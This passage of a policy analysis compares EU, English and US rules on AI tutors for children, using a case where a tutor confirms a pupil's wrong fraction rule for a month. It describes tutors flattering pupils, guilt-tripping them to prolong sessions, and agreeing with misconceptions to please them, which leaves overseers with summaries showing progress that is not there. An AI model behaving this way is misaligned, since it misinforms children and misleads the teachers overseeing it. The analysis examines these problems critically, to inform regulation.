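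The ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective, so the company does not need to have intended the distortion. This matters for models trained on users' reactions, which can learn to pressure lonely pupils without anyone planning it. But the harm threshold excludes many cases. A tutor that makes a child feel guilty about leaving, and so keeps her for ten more minutes in the evening, probably does not meet it. A regulator would have a much stronger case if the tutor kept her up most nights for a term and her health suffered.

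The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A school's voice tutor is therefore not allowed to infer boredom from a pupil's tone, but a text tutor can respond when a pupil types "this is boring". Under the English standards, products should look for distress in pupils' language and behaviour and alert the school's safeguarding lead. A product sold in both England and the EU could probably analyse pupils' voices for distress under the EU's safety exception, but it could not use that analysis to adjust the pace of a lesson.

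The English standards on manipulation go far beyond the EU's ban and have no harm threshold. Products should not flatter pupils, sound more confident than is justified, or make pupils feel guilty. They should not tell a pupil that her classmates have already finished, steer her towards paid features, or change how they respond when she tries to leave. They should also stop at a time limit that pupils cannot override, and avoid phrases such as "I think" except in role play with a teaching purpose. The friend-like chatbot that American adolescents preferred would not meet several of these expectations.

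The EU forbids a narrow range of conduct and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. England discourages nearly every tactic that researchers have worried about, but it sets no fines for using them.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, names laws in California, New York and Connecticut. California's took effect in January 2026 and lets people who are harmed sue the company directly. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. California's law applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs, so it may not cover a tutor that only gives lessons.

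States can also use their older laws against misleading consumers. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge, which is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Most of the alleged harms are physical, such as those from encouraging suicide or giving dangerous medical advice, but the states also mention harm to critical thinking. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

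The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to impose penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. OpenAI added that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

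The courts have not decided any of this yet. The claim most relevant to tutoring is a secondary one, that OpenAI falsely described ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". If the states won on that claim, companies would have to be more careful about how they advertise a tutor's accuracy, but they could comply by advertising less, without doing any more testing.

### What must be reported

Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty will apply to educational systems only once the high-risk rules do. Even then, a tutor that taught a child fractions incorrectly for a month would be very unlikely to meet the definition of a serious incident.

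Under the English standards, suppliers should have a formal complaints procedure for safety issues. Alerts about a child's welfare go to the school, and the standards do not call for suppliers to send the department a record of faults. Two schools could therefore find the same error in a tutor without either learning that the other had found it.

In the United States, regulators have mostly had to ask companies for information. In September 2025 the FTC, the federal consumer regulator, ordered several companies to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots and limit harm to children and teenagers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that studies of this kind often take years to produce a public report. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for information about engagement, sycophancy and the treatment of minors (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena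 OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The FTC has since sent its own subpoenas (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

A subpoena can reveal what a company already knows. It will not reveal much about wrong explanations if the company never counted them.

### Who had to notice the wrong fraction rule?

The table applies these rules to the girl's month of lessons.

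| Where she lives and how she uses the tutor | Closest rule | Did anyone have a legal duty to detect the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, for homework or practice | Ban on exploiting a child's age | No, because the harm is too small and the tutor did not exploit her age |
| EU, with reports that count towards her grade | High-risk duties | Not until December 2027, and perhaps not then |
| England, at school | Expectations on sycophancy and testing | No, though the supplier fell short of official guidance |
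| United States | Privacy and consumer-protection law | No, though a state could sue if the company had misled buyers |

The second row shows how little the strictest regime might help the girl. Suppose the high-risk duties already applied, and the tutor confirmed this misconception to one pupil in a hundred. Its maker could test it, truthfully declare a high average accuracy and meet the Act's requirements. The school would have appointed someone to oversee the tutor, but that person would probably see a summary showing the girl doing well, because the tutor had been marking her answers by her own mistaken rule.

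In England, the supplier's position depends on why the tutor agreed with the child's mistake. If it agreed in order to please her, that was sycophancy, which the standards mention by name. If the model got the mathematics wrong, no expectation in the standards fits as closely, although she is equally misinformed in both cases.

In California, she might have had a reminder to take a break if the tutor counted as a companion.

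Her teacher would still be responsible for finding out what pupils know. Unless the month fell in the summer holidays, a class test asking whether 2/3 or 7/8 is larger would quickly reveal the rule.

### Should the rules be stricter?

The best argument for stricter rules is that the present ones leave oversight of the tutor to the child, who is least able to do it. Pupils who don't know the answer are poor at spotting a tutor's mistakes, while the developer has every message and can run thousands of tests. Pupils at the Turkish high school did not notice that practising with an ordinary chatbot had lowered their exam scores, so a regulator that relies on complaints may be slow to learn of such harm.

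The European Commission's distinction between grading and tutoring is also weaker than it seems. The Commission bases it on the greater effect that grades have on a pupil's future. But a pupil can notice and appeal a wrong grade, which she can't do with a false rule that she believes. The Commission also classes tools that place pupils in beginner or advanced courses as high-risk, partly because they could misclassify pupils and limit what they learn. A tutor that wrongly records a pupil as weak and gives her easier questions limits her learning in the same way, on a smaller scale but perhaps every day.

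Opponents can reply that nobody holds human teaching to this standard. Textbooks contain misprints, and in England anyone can work as a private tutor without a qualification. In the LearnLM trial, human reviewers recorded very few factual errors. A law that demanded even fewer might deprive pupils of a tutor that makes fewer mistakes than the help they would otherwise get. This is a good argument against requiring near-perfect accuracy, but a weaker one against requiring companies to measure accuracy, since an adaptive tutor's mistakes are harder for a teacher to find than misprints.

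Strict rules could also push pupils towards worse products. Most American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general chatbots. If the law covered only products sold as tutors, small companies that build them would bear the cost, and pupils might turn to general chatbots that give them the answer straight away. A sensible rule would have to cover any product that its maker promotes for schoolwork.

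Legislators also risk fixing the wrong rules in law, because researchers have barely tested whether, for example, a tutor that never says "I think" is better for children. Guidance is easier to correct. The Department for Education published its standards in January 2025 and within a year had added sections on manipulation, mental health, and cognitive, emotional and social development, whereas the EU needed an amending regulation to change a date. But guidance works only if suppliers follow it, and schools have little means of finding out whether they do.

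More supervision can also increase surveillance of children. The English standards already call for schools to receive reports on how much personal information each pupil shares with a tutor. A legal duty to catch every misconception would give companies a reason to keep and examine even more of what children write.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The law could require companies to test each version of a tutor with scripted pupils, some giving wrong answers and some giving right ones, and to publish the results. Even without a minimum score, schools could then compare products before buying. The tests would probably have caught the problem with this tutor, because teachers know that many children judge fractions by the bottom number. A pupil with a less common misconception would still depend on a teacher to give her the right question.
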